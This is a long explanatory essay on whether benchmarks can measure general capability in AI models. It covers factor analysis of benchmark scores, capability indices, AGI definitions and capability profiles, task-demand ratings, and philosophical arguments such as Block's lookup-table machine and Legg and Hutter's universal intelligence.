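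Critics believe that something like the children's ages explains the general factor in AI. Later models tend to be larger and to cost more to train, and such models tend to do better at everything. In the invented table, the correlations of 0.90 come entirely from the difference between the 2023 and 2026 models. Among Maple, Oak and Pine, every pair of tests has a correlation of −0.5, so a model that is better at one subject tends to be worse at the others.

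To look for this effect, Krakauer divided real models into four periods and analysed the same four benchmarks in each. The main component explained 79% of the variance up to early 2023, 92% in the following year, 80% in mid-2024 and 64% after September 2024, when models that reason at length began to appear. Krakauer sees the decline as a sign of growing specialisation. But the last period contains only four models, and with so few, the main component must explain at least a third of the variance even if the tests are unrelated. Saturated tests may also have lowered the correlations, since they leave little variation to compare. The 92% figure is more informative because it comes from eight models released within about a year. A general factor can therefore appear within one generation, though the models of that year still differed greatly in size and cost.

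Kearns tested the role of model size, measured by the number of parameters, which are the values adjusted during training. Size accounted for 47% of the variation in the largest factor. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size influences several abilities, which in turn influence the scores. This model had no single dominant factor. Instead, three substantial factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the explained variance. Kearns concluded that the general factor reported by Ilić and Gignac was best explained as a stand-in for size.

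Other results in the same thesis support a weaker conclusion. When Kearns removed the effect of size from every task, the average correlation fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. The dominant factor also broke up in much the same way, into 41%, 37% and 14%, when Kearns left size out but kept the curved relationship between ability and scores. So the change of curve, rather than size, seems to explain the break-up. Kearns also hid each task in turn and predicted its scores. For all 19 tasks, predictions based on the other 18 were better than those based on size alone. The task-based predictions used five dimensions, so they do not prove that one is enough, but they do show that the scores contain information about ability that size lacks.

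Parameter count is only part of what goes into training a model, though. A small model trained on a lot of carefully chosen data can beat a larger one, and Kearns had no measure of data or computing power. Krakauer adds that companies train on overlapping text from the internet and work to improve their results on well-known benchmarks. These shared data and goals could raise many scores together even if the underlying skills were mostly unrelated.

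People who favour a general score can accept most of this. An ability is still real if scale causes it, just as a child's reading ability is real even though it improved with age. If greater scale improves mathematics, coding and law together, a general score will predict how a large model does at subjects nobody has tested. Hardy and colleagues provide some support for this, finding that the general factor rises steadily with model size while most of the benchmark-specific factors barely rise.

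The prediction depends on new models being built in roughly the same way as old ones. For example, a developer could train a model heavily on the subjects in an index and raise its general score without improving much else. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns of the opposite case, in which a highly specialised model gets a low score despite being very capable in its own field.

### GPT-6 Astra and the choice of tests

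A general score also depends on which tests go into it. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, improved on the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on one of the two best-known indices but not on the other. According to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, it came first on Epoch AI's index with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. On Artificial Analysis's index, it scored 61 on 3 September, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and five points behind Fable 5.1.

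A four-point lead on Epoch AI's scale is noticeable. With that lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra would score about 58% on a test where Sol scored 50% if the test had WeirdML's slope, and about 70% if it had ARC-AGI's.

The tie on the other index lasted one day. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis changed its mix of tests and corrected some of its grading, which put Astra four points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. After a second revision on 7 September, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) put Astra six points ahead of its predecessor and level with Fable 5.1. The models had not changed, but Astra's score had fallen to 53 because the tests were harder.

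Epoch AI infers difficulty from the results, but Artificial Analysis sets its weights by hand, and they show where the six points came from. The 7 September version gave a 10% weight to a new test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, which covers work at a computer's command line. Astra scored 59% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 40%, which adds about 1.9 points to Astra's lead. Another two points came from the hallucination rate, which measures how often a model makes up an answer when it does not know the right one. It has a weight of only 5%, but Astra's rate was 51%, against 92% for its predecessor. Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval-AA, a test based on tasks from 44 occupations, so an index of that test alone would have ranked Astra lower.

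Epoch AI's method avoids hand-set weights, but its overall scores still depend on the mix of subjects tested. Lee's separate subject scores show Astra with a record 170 in mathematics but behind Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. With more programming tests and fewer mathematics tests, Fable 5.1 could have ranked first overall.

Defenders of a general score can answer that both indices put the same few models near the top and disagreed only about small gaps. By mid-November they agreed more closely. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, and Hong reports that the same two models led Epoch AI's index. Hardy and colleagues found a similar pattern on a larger scale when they ranked models by the general factor instead of the published average. About 90% of the models in the top tenth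 stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. A general score therefore separates generations of models much better than it ranks two leading models.

Agreement between indices is weaker evidence if they leave out the same abilities. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests from clinical psychology, including Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker completes a pattern of shapes. The combined result correlated strongly with the models' average on standard benchmarks (0.86). But scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices barely correlated with that average (0.09), while they correlated strongly with scores on ARC-AGI-2 (0.87). That last figure comes from only six models, so it may be a coincidence. If larger samples confirm it, a general score from standard benchmarks mostly leaves out this kind of visual reasoning.

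### A scale of differences between models

Even a perfectly stable general factor would describe only how models differ from one another. If every law score in the invented table fell by 10 points, the correlations and the 93% would stay the same, although all six models would be worse at law. If researchers then added a test of tying shoelaces and every model scored zero, the scores on it would not vary, so the test would drop out of the analysis and the general factor would look as strong as before. A high percentage of variance explained therefore does not measure how wide a range of tasks any one model can do.

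Item response theory has a related limitation. Epoch AI's scale measures how difficult a benchmark is for AI models, which may have little to do with how difficult it is for people. The ARC-AGI-3 games would have rated as extremely difficult at their release, although ordinary people could finish them. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an online analysis that adds human results to Epoch's index, reports that a single scale of difficulty fails when tests are trivial for people and hard for AI. It therefore estimates four abilities for each test-taker instead of one.

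Haznitrama and colleagues found a similar mismatch within their three tests. Eight of their ten models had a pattern of difficulty across conditions that was unrelated or even opposite to the human pattern. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched people's pattern about as closely as people matched one another's.

The usual defence is that a relative scale can still be useful. Chess ratings predict who will win without showing how close anyone is to perfect play, and a capability index can likewise track progress without defining an endpoint. That is enough for comparing models or measuring the speed of progress. But researchers need a standard from outside the scale to decide whether a model has reached human-level generality or can do a particular job. One example is Epoch AI's trial of models on its own staff's work. Correlations among benchmarks also cannot show whether higher scores predict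 better results in such work.

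## The view that general ability is a profile and needs planned coverage

Some researchers want test builders to list the abilities that make up general intelligence before choosing tasks to cover each one. A model's result is then a capability profile, with a separate score for each ability. In this view, the fact that current AI fails a task is a poor reason to include it. A collection that grows by adding whatever AI fails could end up with fifty tests of programming and none of memory.

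This view distinguishes tasks from abilities. *AI Evaluation* (2014) defines a cognitive ability as a property that lets an individual perform well across a range of information-processing tasks. New tasks appear all the time, but if a few dozen abilities underlie them, testing those abilities also provides evidence about untried tasks. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with the high jump in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. An athlete who has cleared 85% of attempts may have faced mostly low bars, but if we know the athlete's limit is two metres, we can predict a failure at three.

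A planned list also includes abilities that no model has, which score zero in a profile but drop out of a factor analysis. The ADeLe Team, whose own method rates tasks by the abilities they demand, says factor analysis works well for people because the structure of human abilities is stable and psychologists spent decades developing varied tests. The team thinks factor studies of AI disagree mainly because models change rapidly and the sets of benchmarks are narrow.

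### Ten components and a score out of 100

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) drew up such a list in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range and level of its cognitive abilities. Their list adapts Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of factor analyses of human test results. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

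The list has ten components, each worth 10 points:

| Component | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer a rule from a few examples | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
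| Long-term memory storage | Summarize the draft a user shared yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses of a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognize a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Multiply three numbers quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Most components have several parts. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, gives 4 points for induction, 2 each for deduction and theory of mind (working out what other people believe), and 1 each for planning and adaptation. GPT-5 lost 2 of the 4 points for induction and the only point for adaptation. Adaptation requires a system to infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback on its choices.

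Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks but do not fix a set of questions. Anyone can grade a system with the best tests available at the time, and a high score on a particular dataset usually isn't enough to earn the points. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model for the test. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that two graders may therefore reach different totals.

GPT-5's profile is very uneven, with full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. Developers often work around the memory problem by giving a model the same collection of documents in every session. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they make a system look more general than it is.

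These profiles have not kept up with new models. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expected GPT-5.4 to do better, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100% on every component. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra's published results with a long list of proposed tests. Astra had results in reasoning, computer use, software engineering and science, but nobody had directly tested it on some of the other proposed parts of general intelligence. The society also notes that a profile has to describe a single system. OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, came from a stronger internal model, so it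 doesn't count towards Astra's profile even though Astra formalized and checked it.

### What an average hides

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score can mislead, and they recommend publishing the whole profile with it. In an example almost identical to theirs, one system scores 100% on nine components and 0% on memory storage, while another scores 80% on all ten. The first system appears closer to AGI because its average is 90% rather than 80%, but it would forget every conversation as soon as the conversation ended.

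Combining the scores with a geometric mean reverses the order of the two systems. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so a single zero makes it zero. The first system then gets 0%, while the second still gets 80%.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats these two rules as points on a continuous range. The general rule raises each score to a power p, averages the results and then reverses the power:

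combined score = (average of scoreᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. At p = 0.5 the system with no memory storage gets 0.9², or 81%, and is almost level with the one that scores 80% on everything. As p approaches 0, the rule becomes the geometric mean, and p = −1 gives the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. Fourati's preferred measure averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. Applied to the two OpenAI models, with a total of 58% for GPT-5 from an earlier version of its scores, the rules give very different results:

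| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's combined measure | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5's geometric mean should be zero, because its score for memory storage is zero. It comes out at 16% only because Fourati replaces zeros with a millionth of the full score. With the current scores in the first table, replacing them with a thousandth would give about 31%, and a billionth about 8%.

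The stricter rules also make the total depend heavily on one component. If GPT-5's memory storage rose from 0% to 30% and nothing else changed, its ordinary average would rise from 57% to 60%, but its geometric mean would rise from about 15% to 54%. Improving the weakest ability probably matters more than the ordinary average implies, but this improvement seems unlikely to make a system more than three times as general.

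Fourati defends the combined measure by comparing it with ARC-AGI-2, on which versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18%, closer to the combined measure's 24% than to the ordinary average of 58%. This is weak support because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human ability are different quantities, and scores on an easier test would have been closer to the ordinary average.

Hendrycks and colleagues set the threshold for AGI at 100%, which a system can reach only by scoring 100% on every component. The rule for combining component scores therefore doesn't affect whether a system counts as AGI, only how far from AGI it appears to be. But most people quote the score to show that distance, since nobody has reported a system at 100%.

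### Who sets the weights

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten components equally to emphasize breadth, but accept that other weights could be reasonable. Doubling the weight of memory storage to 20% and shrinking the others proportionally would lower GPT-5's total from 57% to about 51%. In principle, changing the weights could move the total anywhere from 0% to 100%, because GPT-5's component scores span that range.

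Leaving an ability off the list amounts to giving it a weight of zero. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts six broad human abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues left out, including smell, touch and control of movement. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure a system's mind rather than the quality of its sensors and motors. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same psychological theory but gives half of its generality score to sensorimotor ability, because physical experience is important to human thought. A system that scored 57% on the cognitive half and zero on the sensorimotor half would get less than 29% overall.

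*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that the theory of human cognition specifies which broad abilities exist, and that people who want to announce or deny AGI can't revise it. But the theory doesn't specify how to adapt human tests to machines, how to weight the abilities or how to add them up.

Prunty and colleagues let workers set the weights. They asked 410 employees in six occupational fields how important each of 18 abilities was for their work, then combined the answers with profiles of six AI systems. This suits a company that wants to know which jobs a system might help with. It cannot provide one set of weights for general intelligence, since a different workforce might choose differently. Like other averages, the result also doesn't show whether a system reaches the minimum level that a job requires. Prunty and colleagues therefore use it to choose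 promising systems for a trial, much as an employer might use an aptitude test to shortlist applicants.

### Google DeepMind's comparison with people

Google DeepMind's 2023 framework, *Levels of AGI*, separates how many kinds of task a system can do from how well it does them, instead of giving a total score. According to Todd's summary, "competent AGI" matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults over a wide range of non-physical tasks, "expert AGI" matches the 90th, and the highest level outperforms everyone. Todd reports that even the 2025 update put current systems at the lowest level, "emerging AGI". But "a wide range of tasks" does not specify which tasks a test should include.

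*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties to make the range more definite. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Speed is one of the ten components in *A Definition of AGI*, but Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues treat it as a separate measurement because it depends partly on hardware and networks.

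In their procedure, researchers first test a system on many private tasks for each faculty, in varied formats, and an independent party checks the tasks and results. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they calculate the percentage of those adults the system outperforms on each faculty. A system below the median on any faculty has a significant weakness, which its strengths on other faculties cannot hide. The procedure also replaces the judgement of individual graders with a measured human baseline.

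It also sets a higher standard than "median" suggests. Suppose people's scores on each faculty follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5. Only about one person in eleven would then be above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, it would be about one in a thousand. A system that scores above the median on all ten would have a more even profile than most people. But the comparison group is less demanding than the skilled adults used in 2023, so the new percentiles do not translate directly into the old levels.

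So far the framework is mostly a plan. Burnell and colleagues show profiles only for hypothetical systems, and they report large gaps in existing tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. They also leave a difficult question about tools to each test's designers. They want to evaluate whole systems, including built-in tools, and to measure how well a system keeps track of information, whatever mechanism it uses. An agent that writes notes to a file and reads them the next day could therefore do well on memory. Hendrycks and colleagues might treat the same notes as a workaround and still give the agent few points for memory storage. Until researchers agree on whether such notes count as memory, two memory scores for the same 2026 agent could differ greatly even if everyone agrees on what it can do.

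### Rating tasks by what they demand

A profile is more useful if it predicts results on new tasks. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduced a method for this called ADeLe (annotated demand levels). Experts write rubrics for 18 scales, which include reasoning, attention, metacognition and knowledge of various sciences. One scale, volume, reflects how long a task would take a person. A language model applies the rubrics to every question in a set of existing benchmarks. The ratings for one question form its demand profile, which *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes as what a fully competent solver would need to answer it.

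The next step is to run an AI model on the questions and see how its success rate changes as the demand on each scale rises. Suppose a model can handle reasoning up to level 4 but chemistry only up to level 2, and scores 70% on the benchmark overall. If a question needs level 3 in both, the overall score would suggest that the model will probably succeed, but its profile suggests that it will fail because of the chemistry.

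To make such predictions for all 18 scales at once, researchers train a separate statistical model on the ratings and the AI model's past results. The ADeLe Team reports its accuracy for 15 AI models as AUROC, which is the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.85 on tasks the predictor had not seen, only slightly below the 0.78 to 0.88 on new questions from familiar tasks. The ratings therefore work fairly well for new kinds of question, though a predictor with an AUROC of 0.80 still misorders one in five success-failure pairs. All 15 models, which include GPT-4o and o1, are old by the standards of December 2026, and the team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since.

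The same ratings can be used to check whether a benchmark tests the abilities its builders say it does. The ADeLe Team did this for 14 benchmarks and gave each a percentage. The percentages match the number of abilities that are both claimed and tested, divided by the number that are claimed, tested or both. SciBench, a science test, had the highest, at 40% (two out of five abilities). Omni-Math had 33%, ChemLLMBench 25%, and MMLU-Pro and MATH 17% each. The other nine, including questions from the SAT and LSAT admission tests, had 0%.

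A benchmark that tests the one ability it claims to test and five others gets a low percentage, one out of six, so its scores give some information about that ability but also reflect the others. A zero is worse, because the benchmark tests none of the abilities it claims to test. These results depend on the rubrics and on where the team drew the line between testing an ability and merely involving it. They also concern what an AI model's score means, so an admission test may still be useful for choosing among students who all have the other abilities it requires.

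### Whether human categories fit machines

The list of abilities in *A Definition of AGI* comes from research on how people differ, so it may give little space to abilities that nearly every adult has. Prunty and colleagues see a similar problem in standard lists of job skills, which emphasize what distinguishes one applicant from another and take for granted the basic abilities that AI may lack.

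Tests designed for humans can also give misleading results when a machine takes them. Many are short, and their questions, or close copies, are probably in the training data. A model may pass a theory of mind test by recognizing a familiar story about someone who is mistaken, even if it can't work out what people believe in a new situation. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording the questions, while Burnell and colleagues want private ones. Both measures reduce the effect of memorization, but neither shows that "theory of mind" is a single ability in a language model, as it may be in a person.

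Defenders can answer that a list of human abilities describes what a system must be able to do to match people, however it works inside. Burnell and colleagues take this position, though they expect some human categories to prove irrelevant to AI and some AI abilities to fit none of them. Language models, for example, take in text directly, without seeing it. The ADeLe Team goes further and says that the initial choice of list matters little, because researchers can drop any category that doesn't help predict which tasks a given model will fail. This is the most convincing reply, but so far it supports ADeLe much more than the other two lists. Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to performance on real tasks.

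ADeLe may have its own circularity, because a language model rates the questions used to test language models. Prunty and colleagues, who adopted the method, reply that the rater only applies rubrics written by human experts, and that studies have found that such raters agree well with people.

### Abilities that nobody listed

A planned list can cover only the abilities someone thought to include. Todd suspects that a system with 100% on *A Definition of AGI* would still fall short of AGI, because some abilities are hard to turn into a benchmark. Planning, for instance, counts for 1 point in 100, and the sample task is to arrange a 14-day trip to three cities. A system could earn that point and still be unable to supervise a building project for six months, when contractors cancel and the client changes their mind. The definition also leaves out autonomous agency, as *Definitional alignment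 before capability alignment* notes, so a system might reach 100% without being able to pursue a goal on its own.

The obvious remedy is to add more items, and both Hendrycks and colleagues and Burnell and colleagues expect others to revise their lists. ADeLe offers a way to notice a missing ability. If a model reliably solves one group of tasks and fails another with almost identical ratings, the two groups probably differ in some ability that the 18 scales leave out. But this works only if the collection already includes tasks that need that ability. Planned coverage therefore still depends on people looking for surprising failures, and Burnell and colleagues ask for some tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI.

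## The view that no set of tasks can measure general capability

The most sceptical researchers think that no set of tasks, however large or carefully chosen, supports a conclusion about general ability. They argue that any benchmark contains a limited number of tasks, and that a good score shows only that a system can do tasks like those. They still consider benchmarks useful for comparing systems on a particular job.

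### The museum of everything

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) argues that a dataset cannot represent all of vision or language, because it is finite and particular people assembled it in a particular setting. The paper compares general benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street picture book that is supposed to show everything in the whole wide world. Grover walks through a carrot room and a hall of very light things, then opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outside. The paper discusses only claims about one broad ability at a time, not AGI, but if a dataset cannot support those claims, it can hardly support a claim about every ability at once.

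One of their two main examples is ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs that shaped computer vision in the 2010s. Its creators hoped to map the world of objects, but they took their categories almost unchanged from a database of English words that linguists had built for another purpose. About 45% of the images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. Searching for images in Hindi instead of English would have produced very different pictures of weddings and spices.

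The other example is GLUE, a test of general language understanding. Its creators asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals and discarded many for practical reasons such as licensing or awkward formats. All the tasks they kept involved classifying a single English sentence or a pair of sentences. Even so, when a Microsoft model beat the human score on SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor, in January 2021, Microsoft called the result a milestone toward general AI.

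Benchmark builders could fix many of these faults by collecting images from more countries or by planning which language skills to cover. Raji and colleagues answer that expanding a benchmark would not be enough. Understanding language also takes knowledge of the world, which has no natural boundary, so a larger test would still leave most of it out. They would keep benchmarks for concrete tasks with a stated purpose and study broader abilities by other means, such as analysing a system's errors or removing one of its components to see what changes. These methods also examine a finite amount of behaviour, but few people would mistake an error analysis for a measurement of general ability.

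### A review of 445 benchmarks

ImageNet and GLUE are only two cases, and both are old. The review by Bean and colleagues gives a broader picture of how people build benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and found 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. They used GPT-4o mini to narrow these to 522, which 29 specialists read, keeping 445. The review's percentages are approximate, because when reviewers went through 46 of the papers a second time, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

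Few of these papers used statistical tests. About 22% did not define the ability they tested, and only about 41% gave a widely accepted definition. Around two in five benchmarks reused existing material. The paper's results section says 43% took data from earlier benchmarks, while its recommendations and a short online summary by Bean and colleagues give 38% for earlier benchmarks and exams together.

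The figures on sampling matter most to the sceptics' argument. Random sampling means defining a range of possible tasks and drawing from it by chance. Only 17% of the benchmarks chose any of their tasks this way, and 7% used no other method. By contrast, 39% took at least some tasks from data that was easy to obtain.

These facts are about common practice and do not prove that better practice is impossible. Bean and colleagues offer a checklist for people who build benchmarks. Their review also leaves out tests that companies released without peer review and everything published since 2024.

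### A machine that looks up every answer

Even a well-chosen set of tasks would be poor evidence of intelligence if a system with no intelligence could pass it. Ned Block described such a system in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He was writing about the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart.

People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Suppose an enormous team lists every one in which the second speaker's replies make sense, and a machine stores the list. When a judge types a sentence, the machine picks at random one of the listed conversations that begin with it and types the next line. After each further message from the judge, it picks again from the conversations that match the whole exchange so far. The machine can respond sensibly to anything the judge might type, yet in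 Block's words it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and any wit in its replies came from the people who wrote the list.

An ordinary benchmark is much easier to pass this way, since 1,000 fixed questions require only 1,000 stored answers. Block's machine is more troubling because it can also answer the questions the judge never asks. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disagrees, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

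Block argues that his machine only has to be conceivable, because he is arguing against a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. The objection that nobody could build the machine therefore doesn't affect his argument, even though the number of possible conversations is enormous. His rough figures allow for 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences, so a conversation of 100 such sentences could go in 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways, far more than there are particles in the universe.

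### Shieber's reply

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, grants that the machine is conceivable but shows that a fairly short test could rule it out in practice. His argument starts with sampling. If a machine could handle no more than half of all possible conversations, the probability that it would respond sensibly in at least 75 of 100 conversations drawn at random would be at most e^(−100/16), or about 1 in 500. With 1,000 conversations and the same pass mark of 75%, the probability falls to about 1 in 10²⁷. A good result is therefore strong evidence about questions the judge never asked.

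The rest of the argument is that a table of responses would be too large to store. English carries about one bit of information per character, so there are roughly 2ⁿ plausible texts of n characters. Shieber estimates that the universe could store at most 10²⁰⁰ bits, which is less than 2⁶⁷⁰. A table of responses to all plausible texts of 670 characters would therefore not fit in the universe. That is about 140 words, which people speak in under a minute. Even if the universe could store 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, a test of about 800 words would be long enough to rule out such a table.

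The same arithmetic applies to actual AI systems. A one-terabyte file holds about 8 × 10¹² bits, which is less than one bit for each possible text of 43 characters, or about nine words. If a model of that size can handle long questions drawn at random, it cannot be looking up every answer.

Shieber claims only that Block's argument fails, not that passing the test proves intelligence. A program could be far smaller than Block's table and still fall well short of general ability. For example, it might contain methods for 10,000 common types of question and be unable to answer any other type. If those other types made up 1% of the possible questions, the program would probably answer about 99 out of 100 and pass easily.

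The reply also requires random questions that the system cannot know in advance. Shieber compares breaking these conditions to rigging a demonstration, where the questioner keeps to topics that the program handles well. Someone who reads the transcript later can't tell that this happened. A fixed public benchmark meets neither condition, so Shieber's calculation does not rule out memorization there.

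### Why every general score needs weights

Drawing at random from "all possible questions" also requires deciding how likely each question should be to be drawn. A test with half its questions about chess will rank systems differently from one with half about cooking.

Counting every possible problem equally doesn't give a neutral measure of general capability. According to the no-free-lunch theorem, a mathematical result from the 1990s, all learning methods do equally well on new cases when averaged over every possible problem. In a simple example, a system sees the first two digits of a three-digit sequence of 0s and 1s and has to predict the third. One system always predicts that the second digit will repeat, and another that it will change. There are eight possible sequences, and each system is right about four of them. No other rule would do better, because each pair of digits is followed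 once by 0 and once by 1.

Some systems learn better than others in practice because the world contains patterns they can use. But anyone who ranks systems by general ability has to decide which problems count for more. An ordinary benchmark average sets these weights implicitly, usually by counting every included task equally. It can also equate scores that differ greatly in practical value. Raji and colleagues cite the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff's warning that 80% accuracy may be good enough for classifying irises but not for deciding which mushrooms to eat.

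*Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, sets out weights for every task that a computer could present. Legg and Hutter describe intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

- Υ(π) is the intelligence score of an agent π, which is any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
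- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, which can't exceed 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of description.

In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins in each round and rewards the agent for correctly guessing the number of heads. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess. Other games and tests fit the same scheme. Legg and Hutter include only computable environments because no computer could run the others, and most of those would have too little structure for an agent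 to learn anything.

Legg and Hutter justify the weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification. Occam's razor is a rule about what to believe, and it does not obviously follow that success in simple environments should count for more.

The weights also depend on the programming language in which the descriptions are written, because an environment that takes few bits in one language may take many in another. Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a market. In language A, the maze takes 3 bits to describe and the market takes 5, and in language B these lengths are reversed. Two invented agents would then score as follows:

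| Agent | Reward in maze | Reward in market | Score with language A | Score with language B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finch | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Heron | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.056 | 0.131 |

Finch is about twice as intelligent as Heron with language A but only about a third as intelligent with language B, even though neither agent's behavior changes.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that such reversals can be extreme. For any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some choice of language gives it almost the highest possible score. The theoretical agent that gets the top score with one language can score close to zero with another. In one of their constructions, an agent's first action leads either to full reward forever or to none. If the language makes this environment so easy to describe that it receives 99.9% of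 the weight, an agent's score depends almost entirely on that first action.

Leike and Hutter call some of the languages in their proofs unnatural, and no practical benchmark weights its tasks so strangely. But they also report that an attempt to define mathematically which languages are natural failed. Requiring that a language translate easily into a standard one still leaves the standard to be chosen. Their paper shows that scores from the formula, which Hutter helped to devise, are "highly subjective".

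### Measuring generality in place of intelligence

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) proposes directly measuring how widely and reliably a system performs, instead of trying to measure its intelligence. It argues that intelligence tests for AI rest on three assumptions, and it keeps only generality, the idea that a system should do many kinds of task. It drops stability, the idea that a fixed set of tasks can represent all these kinds, and realism, the idea that a real inner property called intelligence explains success.

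They illustrate this with three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains a robot on all three sports. The second assumes that only handball and badminton matter, so the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" behind all the sports and doesn't find one that works. The story shows that an engineer can aim for breadth without the other two assumptions, but the third engineer's failure is part of the set-up, so it isn't evidence that real systems lack a common ability.

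Dhar and colleagues define generality as a system's expected performance on tasks drawn from a distribution, which specifies how likely each task is. This avoids disputes about the nature of intelligence, but the distribution still assigns each task a weight. They also argue that evaluating a system on many tasks gives better guarantees about its performance on unseen ones, because with n tasks a standard bound on error tightens by a factor of about √n. The guarantee applies only to new tasks from the same distribution, so it cannot show that the distribution was a good choice.

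Dhar and colleagues also want evaluators to look beyond the average, because two systems can have the same average even if one fails only the hardest tasks and the other fails trivial ones. They plot success against difficulty and define a second measure of generality as 1 divided by the spread of the successes. Used alone, this measure is seriously flawed because it can give a more capable system a lower score. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder gets about 3.5, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 10 gets about 0.11. The measure therefore makes sense only alongside a measure of how difficult a task the system can handle.

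### Tests as samples

If the sceptics' arguments held without qualification, they would rule out much ordinary measurement. A driving examiner watches a candidate on a few roads, and a polling company interviews a thousand people to learn about millions. Both rely on the sample resembling the rest. Unlike the museum, a test does not have to catalogue the world. Mental tests for people also rely on samples, and their results help predict job performance.

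Bean and colleagues likewise treat the questions in a benchmark as a sample from a much larger set. Kearns describes two checks that benchmarks should pass before anyone combines them into an estimate of one ability. Their scores should agree with one another, which psychologists call convergent validity, and agree less with scores on tests of other abilities, which they call discriminant validity.

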